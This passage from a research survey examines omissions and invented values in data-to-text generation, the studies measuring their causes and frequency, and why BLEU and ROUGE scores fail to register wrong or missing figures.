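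### Whether an omission is an accuracy error

Thomson and colleagues accept that accuracy in a simple task like E2E covers both added and missing attributes, but argue that this definition fails for longer summaries of large datasets. A 300-word text can't convey 1,000 data points, so even a good summary omits most of its input. There are also many correct ways to summarize a basketball game, and no exact set of facts that a summary must include. They consider whether a text contains the most useful insights to be a question of content selection, not accuracy.

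The argument clearly works against the every-record standard. RotoWire's professional summaries leave out more than 95% of a game's records, and nobody would call them 95% inaccurate. It is less convincing when a missing value changes what the remaining words suggest. Suppose that only the first three quarters of the revenue table are available, and a summary of the year so far reads:

> Revenue rose from 40 million in the first quarter to 55 million in the second.

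Both figures are right, but a reader will think that business is improving when revenue has just fallen to 30 million. Thomson and colleagues' own category of context errors can cover this, so even under their definition, some omissions are accuracy errors. They apply the category to a generated baseball report that says a player called Prado "advanced to third" but doesn't mention that he had come on as a substitute for the runner at second base. They suggest that a reader could wrongly infer that there was no substitution.

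Other omissions leave every sentence true and not obviously misleading, but still change a decision. A coastal forecast might give the cloud, rain and temperature correctly but leave out an evening gale. Someone who relied on it to take a small boat out could be in danger. Reiter gives a clinical example from work by Moramarco and colleagues, in which a patient tells a doctor about feeling hot all the time. Leaving this out of the consultation summary could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

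Whether these omissions are accuracy errors depends on what readers infer from them. People expect a marine forecast to mention gales, so they take a forecast that mentions none to mean there will be none. Similarly, according to a comment on Reiter's post, many healthcare systems assume a service was not performed if nobody documented it. Where readers have such firm expectations, an omission misleads them as much as a false statement would. Readers have fewer firm expectations of a basketball summary, although they would certainly expect the final score.

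Thomson and colleagues' distinction is useful as long as researchers measure both. If they count only false statements, a system can improve its score by writing less, and a one-sentence summary that correctly names the winner would get a perfect score. A count of one kind of error also doesn't reliably indicate the other. Dušek and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off in the E2E competition, where systems that added less tended to omit more. Huidrom and colleagues found the opposite on WebNLG, with a correlation of 0.72 between systems' omissions and additions. Much of that correlation comes from the two systems with the most omissions, and without them it is only about 0.36.

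In medicine, omissions may be the larger danger. Reiter cites a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues examined language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of these were omissions. The study concerned medical advice, so the proportions may not apply to summaries of data.

### Why omissions are hard to mark

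Unlike a false statement, an omission leaves no words for an annotator to underline, so someone who reads only the text may not notice that anything is wrong. In the E2E competition, judges who saw the outputs without the data ranked Sheff2 first of 21 systems for naturalness. Judges who also saw the data ranked it in the bottom two for overall quality, most likely because it left so much out.

Huidrom and colleagues solved the problem by having annotators go through the input one fact at a time and mark as omitted any part that the text did not express. This is practical for WebNLG's short inputs, but not for the hundreds of records for a basketball game.

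To find omissions in a summary, annotators first need a list of the content that matters. Reiter describes an early approach, the Pyramid method of 2004, which checks a summary against a list of content it should include. Moramarco and colleagues instead asked medical experts to judge whether the important content was present. Either way, people have to decide what is important, and they often disagree.

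*OmitEHR* (2026) had two clinicians independently review 250 possible omissions that a program had found in 25 generated summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, and both considered 71 meaningful. By contrast, a majority of Thomson and colleagues' verifiers confirmed about 95% of the basketball errors they checked. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but judging whether a missing fact matters seems much harder than judging whether a stated one is false.

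This difficulty may be one reason researchers have paid less attention to omissions. Reiter searched the papers from two major language-technology conferences in 2025. At one, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At the other, 64 mentioned hallucination and one mentioned omission.

### Grading omissions by severity

A plain count of omissions can mislead because some matter much more than others. *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to write Spanish weather reports for Galicia. Each input table gave the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night. A program counted an omission whenever the text did not name a type of weather in the table, and it found at least one in 160 of 272 reports.

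A meteorologist examined a random selection of these omissions and considered many acceptable. One report contained the phrase "open skies will prevail" when the table listed high clouds. The program counted this as an omission, but the meteorologist thought the wording conveyed the right information. In some cases the meteorologist preferred the omission, because a report that covered everything would have been long and repetitive.

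The study doesn't report how many omissions were acceptable. The meteorologist used a three-point scale, from admissible to inadmissible, only for the 46 hallucinations the program found, and rated 12 of them admissible. Although omissions were more frequent, the meteorologist generally regarded hallucinations as more misleading.

According to Thomson and colleagues, Moramarco and colleagues divided the errors in medical summaries into critical and non-critical. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) grades 293 omissions, which researchers created by removing facts from clinical notes, as critical, supporting or peripheral. The researchers built this collection to test language models as checkers, and the models did worse on omissions than on added or altered facts.

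The researchers also recorded how much of each missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. None of it did in 150 cases, part of it did in 86, and all of it did in 57. A doctor who read the whole note would lose no information in those 57 cases, even if the missing fact was critical.

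## Why models invent and drop values, and how often

Researchers have proposed several causes for wrong and missing values, some in the training texts, some in how a model reads its data, and some in the data themselves. They have tested a few of these causes by changing one thing and counting the errors again, but the evidence for the others is mainly examples.

### Training texts that don't match their data

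A network learns whatever relation holds between the data and the texts in its training set. If analysts often skipped a quarter in their revenue summaries, a network trained on those summaries would learn to skip quarters. If the analysts often attributed a rise to "strong demand", which isn't in the table, the network would learn to add explanations.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser tested this on the E2E restaurant descriptions. A program could not easily correct the texts, so they corrected the data instead. Their script identified the values each text expressed and rewrote the list of attributes to match. For example, if a text about the Cotto coffee shop didn't mention the riverside, the script deleted that value from the input. They then trained the neural system TGen on different versions of the data and measured its slot error rate on the original test inputs.

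| Training data | Slot error rate without reranking | Slot error rate with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% |
| Both corrected | 0.97% | 0.12% |

With reranking, TGen generates several candidate texts and keeps the one that a separate classifier rates as the best match for the input. Full cleaning removed 94% of the errors without reranking and 97% with it. Cleaning alone gave a lower error rate than reranking alone (0.97% against 4.27%). Most of the gain came from correcting omissions in the training pairs. This is consistent with the errors TGen made with reranking alone, where missing values accounted for 4.11 of the 4.27 percentage points.

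The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, which could have made the results look better than they were. But when the researchers manually checked 100 outputs from the model trained on fully cleaned data, with reranking, they found no missing values, down from 22 with the original training data.

Mismatched pairs may not explain the whole difference. Cleaning also raised the number of distinct training inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, and Dušek and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of more accurate training data from that of more varied data. The original test inputs were longer than the training inputs, averaging 6.9 attributes instead of 5.5, which may have encouraged omissions. Cleaning reduced the error rate of a second network, SC-LSTM, only from 31.5% to 29.4%, apparently because that network performed poorly on the dataset in general.

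Larger pretrained models might be less sensitive to such mismatches, but the evidence is weaker. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve models on five datasets. For six of the models, they sorted test examples by how far the reference text differed from the data. Automatic consistency scores fell as the difference grew, though less for the larger models in each family. However, they varied the mismatch only in the test examples, not in the training examples. Some of their scoring also compared the output with the reference text, so even a perfectly faithful output would lose points when the reference differed from the data.

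### Sentence patterns that need missing data

Basketball summaries commonly end with each team's next game, so a network trained on them learns to write a sentence that names an opponent and a venue. That sentence may have been true in the training data, because its writer could look up the schedule. If the input doesn't include the schedule, the network still produces a next word, and the most probable one is usually the name of some other team. The Phoenix Suns' invented trip to Boston probably arose this way.

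Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, found signs of similar habits in descriptions of ToTTo's election tables. One table's title named Chuck DeVore, who had lost to another candidate. Two T5 models trained on ToTTo treated him as the main candidate and got the result wrong. Once the researchers added the missing votes and parties, two prompted Llama 2 models described the election correctly, but the T5 models still described DeVore as either beating or losing to all the other candidates.

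The researchers suggest that T5 had learned this pattern from similar tables. That is plausible, but Llama 2 also differs from T5 in size and pretraining, and it received prompts written for the individual tables. Llama 2 has the problem too. Joseph Haslet ran for governor in 1804 and 1807 and lost both times, but all four models wrote that he had won both, even after the researchers added his party and a clearer column header.

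Prompted models can also copy irrelevant content from an example in the prompt. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, had no room in the prompt for a complete solved example, so they tried including only the example's text, without its data. The models then wrote about entities from the example when describing unrelated data.

Even training on clean texts can increase errors if the new task calls for a different kind of text. Song and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on WebNLG's short factual texts and then had it write weather forecasts. It made 16.7 errors per forecast, up from 6.1 before the training. The 32-billion-parameter version improved slightly, from 2.5 errors to 1.9, so the increase may be limited to small models.

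### Mistakes in copying, comparing and calculating

A model can also make mistakes when its input contains all the necessary data. With the revenue table, it might report the second quarter's 55 million as the third quarter's revenue, wrongly say that revenue peaked in the second quarter, or add the four figures up to 185 million instead of 195 million.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models cite a value incorrectly or leave out part of the table that the task requires. In one of their examples, a model mistook an entry in the "Organization" column for the name of an award. In another, a model listed the rows of a table but skipped the one for 23 October. They tested nine models with between 1.7 billion and 20 billion parameters, mostly on questions about Wikipedia tables. To find the mistakes, they used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which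 was also given the correct answer to each question and was about 93% accurate in a manual check.

On these questions, gpt-oss-20b made at least one such mistake in 5.7% of its responses, Qwen3-8B in 14.0%, Qwen3-1.7B in 35.5% and Llama 4 Scout in 46.5%. The rates include mistakes in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and almost half of Qwen3-8B's responses with a mistake still ended in the right answer. Qwen3-8B's rate was 18.5% when it described ToTTo tables.

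The layout of the table made only a modest difference. Qwen3-8B's error rate was 14.0% with JSON (a format that labels every value), 14.3% with a Markdown table and 17.5% with comma-separated values. Telling the model not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything reduced the rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Training a model to answer questions about tables didn't help. One version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 76% of the questions correctly, up from 43%, but its rate of reading mistakes rose from 17.6% to 19.3%.

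These mistakes seem to come more from lapses than from a lack of ability. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each question eight times, and for 1,509 questions it misread the table in some attempts but not in others. Keeping only the attempts with the fewest mistakes raised accuracy on those questions from 65% to 70%. Within a single response, though, a model often repeats its first mistake because it relies on what it has already written instead of rechecking the table.

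Comparisons are harder to get right when the table doesn't contain the quantity being compared. In the ToTTo study, four models had to determine whether a minister was the shortest- or longest-lived from only the years of birth and death, and all four were wrong. Adding the total time in office and a prompt written for this example corrected the output of both Llama 2 models but not of either T5 model.

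It is less clear how many wrong numbers come from bad arithmetic. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) attributes wrong figures in financial summaries mainly to a weak connection to the source data, and rules out poor arithmetic as the primary cause. Its own test doesn't support such a firm conclusion. On 50 financial calculations with a strictly specified answer format, the trained model gave the exact answer in 6% of cases and came within 1% of it in 32%. A model that miscalculates this often could easily put wrong totals into a summary.

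### Badly presented input

Some errors come from incomplete input. A ToTTo system receives only the highlighted cells, and annotators sometimes left out a cell that the sentence needs. In the table for Washington's 1996 congressional election, they highlighted Eleanor Holmes Norton's name and the Republican candidate's 7.54% of the vote, but not Norton's 90%. Llama 2-13B wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and that the Republican had received 22.38%, a number that is not in the table. When the input included Norton's party and share of the vote, the model gave both results correctly.

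Sundararajan and colleagues looked for such problems in ToTTo's politics tables. They examined 754 outputs from each of two T5 models. The smaller model made factual errors in 17% of its texts, and another 36% had omissions but no other errors. For the larger model, the figures were 11% and 29%. The researchers then corrected the inputs by hand for the 210 cases with factual errors. They added missing cells, split up cells that held several candidates with their parties and votes, cut very long tables to at most 20 rows, and replaced unclear headers such as "±" with descriptions such as "± seats compared to the previous election". They also selected 40 difficult cases for Llama 2.

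| Model | Inputs | Errors before correction | Errors after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2-13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

The corrections worked best where the input had been missing information. They did little to reduce additions. On the 40 difficult inputs, Llama 2-7B added unsupported material five times both before and after the corrections, and Llama 2-13B did so seven times before and five times after. The prompt had included an instruction to use only the table.

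Omissions became more common. Among the 40 difficult inputs, the number of texts with omissions but no factual errors rose from none to six for T5-base and from four to eight for Llama 2-13B. Some texts that had misreported a value now left it out.

The reductions probably overstate what the same corrections would achieve on ordinary tables. The researchers chose inputs that had already produced errors, so even an irrelevant change to the wording might have removed some of them, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. One researcher also did nearly all the annotation. Still, examples like Norton's, where a missing cell explains a specific wrong number, are strong evidence that input problems cause many errors. The same team's later basketball study also supports this, since labelled fields led to far fewer errors than raw log entries.

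Missing units cause similar problems because models guess them, as Kasner and Dušek noticed. The guess is usually right for temperatures but risky for wind speed, which could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. Models also tended to report identifiers, timestamps and other technical fields, so the researchers removed these and added units before their main test.

### Prior knowledge that conflicts with the data

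When Llama 2-7B was given a poorly structured table of the 2014 Senate elections, it left out the listed candidates. It instead described the national result, including the election date and the size of the new majority, none of which was in the input. It had presumably learned these details in training. A model may also replace a value in the data with one from its training, which matters when the data are newer than that training or describe something unusual.

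Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this in September 2026 with facts about Czech and Slovak life. They prepared three versions of the data: a true one, a counterfactual one with real names and values swapped for others of the same type, and a fictional one with invented entities. Nine models classified each input as true, counterfactual or fictional, then described it in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each description from 1 to 5.

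On the 912 sets of facts that existed in all three versions, counterfactual data lowered the average rating by only 0.05 points and fictional data by only 0.03. Even this small difference may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On a sample that people also rated, its ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true data but only 0.16 for counterfactual data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the drop was 0.18 points, but its ratings agreed less well with people's.

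Results were similar when the texts were grouped by how the models themselves had classified the data. Only the small models wrote noticeably less faithful texts about data they had classified as counterfactual (3.44) than about data they had classified as true (3.88). Medium-sized models did slightly better on data they had classified as counterfactual. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

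In individual cases, the input data conflicts with the model's knowledge. Llama 4 Scout changed the year of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013, as given in the data, to the correct 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

An earlier experiment suggests a larger effect. Lango and Dušek had Llama 3.3 describe data from a shared task organised by Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. Some of the data was counterfactual, such as an example that gives Lady Gaga Barack Obama's birth year. Llama 3.3 was also the judge, and it flagged unsupported additions in 21% of the texts about counterfactual data and 3% of the texts about true data. For texts written by a rule-based program, the figures were 7% and 3%. That program contains no world knowledge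 that could conflict with the data, so some of the increase must have another source, most likely the judge.

That comparison leaves most of Llama 3.3's increase unexplained. The two studies may differ because they used different kinds of facts. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts that models were unlikely to know, and even the best model classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, when guessing would give about 33%. A model that never learned a fact has little knowledge that could conflict with the input. Their result is therefore reassuring for obscure data, but less so for famous people and events.

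### Error rates on fresh data

Kasner and Dušek wanted to test prompted models on data that could not have been in their training sets. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they downloaded new records on weather, mobile phones, ice hockey games, general facts and health statistics from public sources. The test set had 100 inputs of each kind and no reference texts. Three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and GPT-3.5 described every input from prompts that contained no solved examples. Crowdworkers and, separately, GPT-4 marked the wrong words in the descriptions.

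The table gives the share of outputs with at least one error of each type. All columns except the last come from the crowdworkers.

| Model | Contradicts the data | Not checkable from the data | Misleading | Other | Any error | Any error, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53% | 57% | 17% | 8% | 86% | 94% |
| Mistral | 54% | 50% | 21% | 14% | 81% | 93% |
| Zephyr | 47% | 42% | 16% | 12% | 76% | 89% |
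| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 29% | 13% | 6% | 61% | 76% |

Weather forecasts had the most errors, averaging more than eight each. Texts generated from short lists of general facts had few contradictions but about one uncheckable statement each, so models seem to pad their texts when they have little to report.

These models are now obsolete. In an August 2026 study, Song and colleagues gave newer models the same test inputs and used GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table shows errors per output, and the average includes the health statistics.

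| Model | General facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.31 |

Crowdworkers found an average of 1.4 errors per GPT-3.5 output, and GPT-4 found 2.4. The change of judge makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but the fall to 0.57 on the same inputs is probably too large to be due to that change alone. GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model by the time of the study.

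Neither study counted omissions as errors, so a model could have made fewer errors just by writing less. Song and colleagues checked for this in their best small models, which had learned from texts written by larger ones. These models made fewer errors than other models of the same size and also covered more of the data.

### Error rates on short inputs and single tables

Models do much better when they only have to express a few facts. In 2024, Mahapatra and Garain's annotators found incorrect or irrelevant facts in 12% to 37% of texts from six models trained on such tasks, the newest of which was Llama 2. They read only 20 texts for each model and dataset, so differences of a few points mean little. In Lango and Dušek's 2025 study of 100 WebNLG inputs, experts found unsupported facts in 5% of Llama 3.3's texts and minor errors, such as misspelt names, in 7%. For BART, an older trained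 network, the figures were 40% and 22%.

In the newest measurement, by Kochelka and colleagues, each input had one to nine facts. Two models with more than 100 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, added unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of their texts and left out facts in 0.3% to 0.5%. The rates varied with whether the models had classified the data as true, fictional or counterfactual. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters added unsupported information in 4% to 13% of their texts and left out facts in 7% to 10%, partly because they could barely write Upper Sorbian. All nine models have open weights. The study used the leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only as possible judges.

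Placing the results side by side shows why nobody can give a single error rate for prompted models.

| Study | Model | Input | What counts | Checker | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasner and Dušek, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Fresh records, often long | Any error, including poor style | Crowdworkers | 61% |
| Lango and Dušek, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | A few WebNLG facts | Unsupported facts | Experts | 5% |
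| Yang and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-8B | ToTTo tables | Miscited or omitted values, including in the reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% |
| Kochelka and colleagues, September 2026 | Two models above 100 billion parameters | One to nine facts | Unsupported information | Kimi K3 | 0.6–0.7% |

Much of the fall from 61% to under 1% over two and a half years comes from differences in the inputs, so it doesn't measure progress. A weather record can run to thousands of tokens, while a WebNLG input fits in a few lines. Within a single study, GPT-4.1 made six times as many errors on weather as on general facts. A longer text also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so a rate per output penalises models that write more.

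What each study counts as an error affects its figure almost as much. Kasner and Dušek count repetition and clumsy wording, and Yang and colleagues count mistakes that a reader of the finished description would never see. Of the four rows, only the ToTTo figure includes omissions.

Results for the same texts can also depend on who or what checks them. GPT-4 found errors in 76% of GPT-3.5's outputs, 15 percentage points more than crowdworkers did. In the shared task, people were stricter than language models, giving the system with the fewest omissions 5.75 out of 7 for completeness, compared with the models' 6.78. Human annotations can also be unreliable. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 108 error annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and considered only 45% fully correct.

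## Why word overlap does not register wrong or missing values

A wrong value only slightly lowers a summary's scores on BLEU and ROUGE, the two standard overlap metrics, often by no more than a harmless synonym does. A correct summary can also score close to zero if its wording differs from the reference.

### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. For each length n from 1 to 4, it uses a precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

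p_n = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the generated text

An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a text can't gain by repeating a word. This cap is called clipping. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

If the generated text has c tokens and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. Without it, a system could get high precision by writing only a few safe words. BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set instead of averaging separate scores (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*). The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

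Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of scores for document summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, so it divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a reference of m words and a generated text of n words:

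R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

A larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, the formula gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many later studies also report for ROUGE-N. In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5, although the second reverses who killed whom.

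### Scoring the revenue sentence

The analyst's sentence about the revenue table makes a convenient reference:

> Revenue fell to 30 million in the third quarter, then rose sharply to 70 million in the fourth.

In lower case, and with punctuation marks counted, it has 20 tokens. Suppose that a system produces the same sentence with 90 in place of 70. The wrong number spoils one single token, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four, and the lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

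BLEU = (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

ROUGE-1 is 19/20, or 0.95. Now suppose that another system writes a correct paraphrase:

> The firm took in 30 million in Q3 and 70 million in Q4.

Eight of its 14 tokens match. (It contains "in" three times, but the reference has the word only twice, so only two count.) ROUGE-1 precision is 8/14 and recall is 8/20, which gives an F1 of about 0.47. No sequence of four tokens matches, so p_4 and BLEU are both 0. Developers often use smoothing, which replaces such zeros with a small positive number. But even if one sequence of four had matched, BLEU would be only about 0.15.

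The same calculation for other changes gives these scores:

| Change to the analyst's sentence | Still correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sharply" becomes "steeply" | Yes | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| "70" becomes "90" | No | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| "rose" becomes "fell" | No | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| "fourth" becomes "second" | No | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "30" and "70" change places | No | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| "Revenue" becomes "Profit" | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |
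| Whole sentence becomes the paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 0.47 |

Swapping the two figures makes both wrong but gives a perfect ROUGE-1, because the summary still contains all the same words. Calling the revenue "profit" also makes both statements wrong, yet this version has the highest BLEU in the table. "Profit" is the first word of the sentence, so it belongs to only one n-gram of each length.

An invented example can show that such failures are possible but not that they matter in practice. The general argument against overlap scores rests on four claims: the scores weight every word equally, they are calculated without the data, a reference text reflects only one of many acceptable choices of what to report, and some reference texts don't match their data.

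### Every word counts the same

Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, tested this on photographs that each had five human-written captions. They treated one caption as a system's output and compared it with the other four, which gave a BLEU of 19.95 out of 100. They then replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with a meaningless placeholder. Replacing "people" lowered BLEU only to 19.53, while replacing "a" lowered it to 9.20, although a reader would miss "people" far more. Changing every "woman" to "man" gave a BLEU of 19.63.

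Replacing "a" lowered BLEU so much because it made up 16.7% of the tokens, while "people" made up only 0.61%. For each 1% of tokens replaced, BLEU fell by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points for all five words tested, which supports the claim well. The claim may even be too generous to BLEU, because when the researchers replaced randomly chosen content words amounting to 16.7% of the tokens, BLEU fell only to 13.63. This is probably because people vary their content words more than their articles, so fewer content words had matched in the first place.

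Some overlap scores, such as CIDEr, which was designed for image captions, give rare words more weight. But changing "woman" to "man" lowered CIDEr only from 0.896 to 0.889.

Real summaries of tables contain the same kind of error. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, the reference sentence gives six as the number of races in the 1956 Grand Prix motorcycle season. The output of a model trained on ToTTo has eight but is otherwise identical. Scored the same way as the revenue sentence, this output has a BLEU of about 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the revenue sentence, because it is longer. In a 337-word basketball summary, one wrong number in an otherwise perfect copy of the reference would leave BLEU at 0.99. Twenty wrong words spread through the summary would still leave it at 0.85, and that is about as many errors as annotators found in a typical generated summary.

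Wrong values lower a word-overlap score, but so do differences in wording, and their effect can easily outweigh that of the errors. Parikh and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one pretrained only on books and the other on books and Wikipedia. On tables unlike those in the training data, the version pretrained on both had a slightly higher BLEU (35.1 against 34.8), but annotators judged only 66.6% of its sentences faithful, compared with 74.2% for the books-only version.

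### The calculation doesn't use the data

Neither formula uses the source table. Thomson and colleagues therefore argue that these scores test whether tokens occur in a reference, which is different from checking whether they are correct. Scored against the RotoWire reference that gives a player's 34 minutes as 43, a summary with the correct figure would lose points, and one that repeated the mistake would gain them.

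How much this matters depends on how well the reference can substitute for the data. In WebNLG, the workers had to express every fact and nothing else, so a wrong value will almost always be a mismatch. But even there, most mismatches are only differences in wording, so a developer can't tell from a low score whether the values are wrong.

### One selection among many

Two people who describe the same table correctly will often choose different facts and different words, which lowers the word overlap between their descriptions. ToTTo's annotators had little freedom because they edited the same Wikipedia sentence, yet Parikh and colleagues measured a BLEU of only 68.98 between their final sentences. By this measure, two people's careful revisions of one sentence differ more than the analyst's sentence differs from the version with the wrong revenue figure.

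The gap is larger for the captions. When Caglayan and colleagues scored human captions against other people's captions of the same photograph, BLEU averaged 19.5. A captioning model scored 30.3 against the same sets of references, probably because it uses the most common phrases more consistently, not because it describes photographs better than people do.

A writer can also lose points for being more helpful. Suppose that a system adds the second-quarter figure that the analyst left out:

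> Revenue fell from 55 million to 30 million in the third quarter, then rose sharply to 70 million in the fourth.

Everything in this sentence is correct, but its BLEU is about 0.80, lower than the 0.86 for the version with a wrong number.

### What an omission costs

Leaving out a value costs points only if the reference mentions it. The second-quarter figure is free to omit, whether or not readers need it. The third-quarter figure isn't, as this sentence shows:

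> Revenue rose sharply to 70 million in the fourth.

This omission sharply lowers both BLEU and ROUGE-1 recall. Nearly all of the sentence's n-grams match the reference, and the four precisions alone would give a BLEU score of 0.90. But the sentence has only ten tokens to the reference's 20, so the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 20/10), or 0.37, reduces BLEU to 0.33. ROUGE-1 recall is 0.50.

BLEU's reaction depends entirely on length, though, and BLEU applies the penalty to the whole test set at once. Suppose that the test set consists of two summaries, each with a 20-token reference. The system's first output is the ten-token sentence above, and its second is an exact copy of the other reference. With 30 tokens against 40, the penalty is 0.72 and BLEU is 0.70. Now the system adds an unsupported sentence to its second output:

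> Profit doubled to 12 million over the same period.

None of the ten tokens in this invented sentence counts as a match, because the copied text has already used up every match. But they bring the total length to 40 tokens, which removes the brevity penalty and raises BLEU to 0.71. This increase is larger than the drop caused by the value missing from another summary.

ROUGE-N recall does not have this loophole, but it never falls when a system adds text, so long summaries have an advantage unless researchers report F1. Neither score distinguishes losing a figure from losing another phrase of the same length.

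In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested more widely how metric scores respond to omissions and other errors. They altered human-written texts one way at a time, for example by changing a number or dropping a phrase. Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much each type of change should lower the score, and the researchers compared these ratings with the actual drop. The study covered 25 metrics and six tasks, including data-to-text generation, for which it used texts from WebNLG 2020. On those texts, most metrics failed to register random additions or dropped names, though names often carry the most important information.

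### References that don't match the data

Dhingra and colleagues call a reference divergent when it contains information that a reader can't infer from the table, or leaves out useful information that a system might correctly include. Their example concerns the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The table gives his dates, his birth in Seattle, his death in Skokie, Illinois, and his occupation and instrument. The reference says that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table doesn't mention the band. They wrote three possible outputs, each of which starts with his name and dates:

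| How the text continues | Supported by the table? | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| "was a drummer" | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The text with the invented band has the highest BLEU. It gains matches from "in the" and "band", and the extra words make it long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. The short text has much higher precision, and without the penalty its BLEU would be about 0.95. ROUGE ranks the best text last, though it doesn't rank the text with the invented band first. The birthplace in the best text is correct and useful, but most of the words added to state it don't occur in the reference.

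Dhingra and colleagues used single sentences only for illustration, and they note that developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set. One bad ranking would matter little if divergent references were rare. To measure how common they are, the researchers asked three workers whether each WikiBio reference in a sample contained only information that follows from its table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. The exact percentage is uncertain because the workers often disagreed about what a table implies (Fleiss' kappa was 0.30).

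ToTTo's annotators found the same problem on a larger scale and had to delete phrases from 85.3% of the original Wikipedia sentences, according to Parikh and colleagues. The final ToTTo references no longer contain this unsupported material, and the WebNLG references never had much of it. The claim about divergent references is therefore much stronger for texts found on the web than for texts written or edited to fit the data.

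Removing the divergent references from a test set only partly solves the problem. Dhingra and colleagues report that the WikiBio references without extra information tend to leave out much of the table. A system that includes more of the table then loses BLEU points, although human judges don't mark it down.

A current model that has read about Dahlquist in training might well write "Silkworm" even if the table doesn't mention the band, and it would get a perfect score for a statement its input doesn't support. In 2019, the researchers thought it very unlikely that a system would add the name in that case.

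### More references, or the table as a reference

Defenders of overlap scores usually argue that one reference is too few. With several references, BLEU credits an n-gram that occurs in any of them, and ROUGE uses the score for the best-matching one. E2E has about eight texts per input, and ToTTo has three for each test table. More references help with different wordings and, to some extent, different selections of content. If another analyst had written "The firm took in 30 million in Q3", much of the paraphrase would match.

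More references also give wrong statements more to match. Take a version of the analyst's sentence that wrongly gives 40 million for the third quarter. Against the original reference, its BLEU is 0.86. Now add another correct reference:

> Revenue rose from 40 million in the first quarter to 70 million in the fourth.

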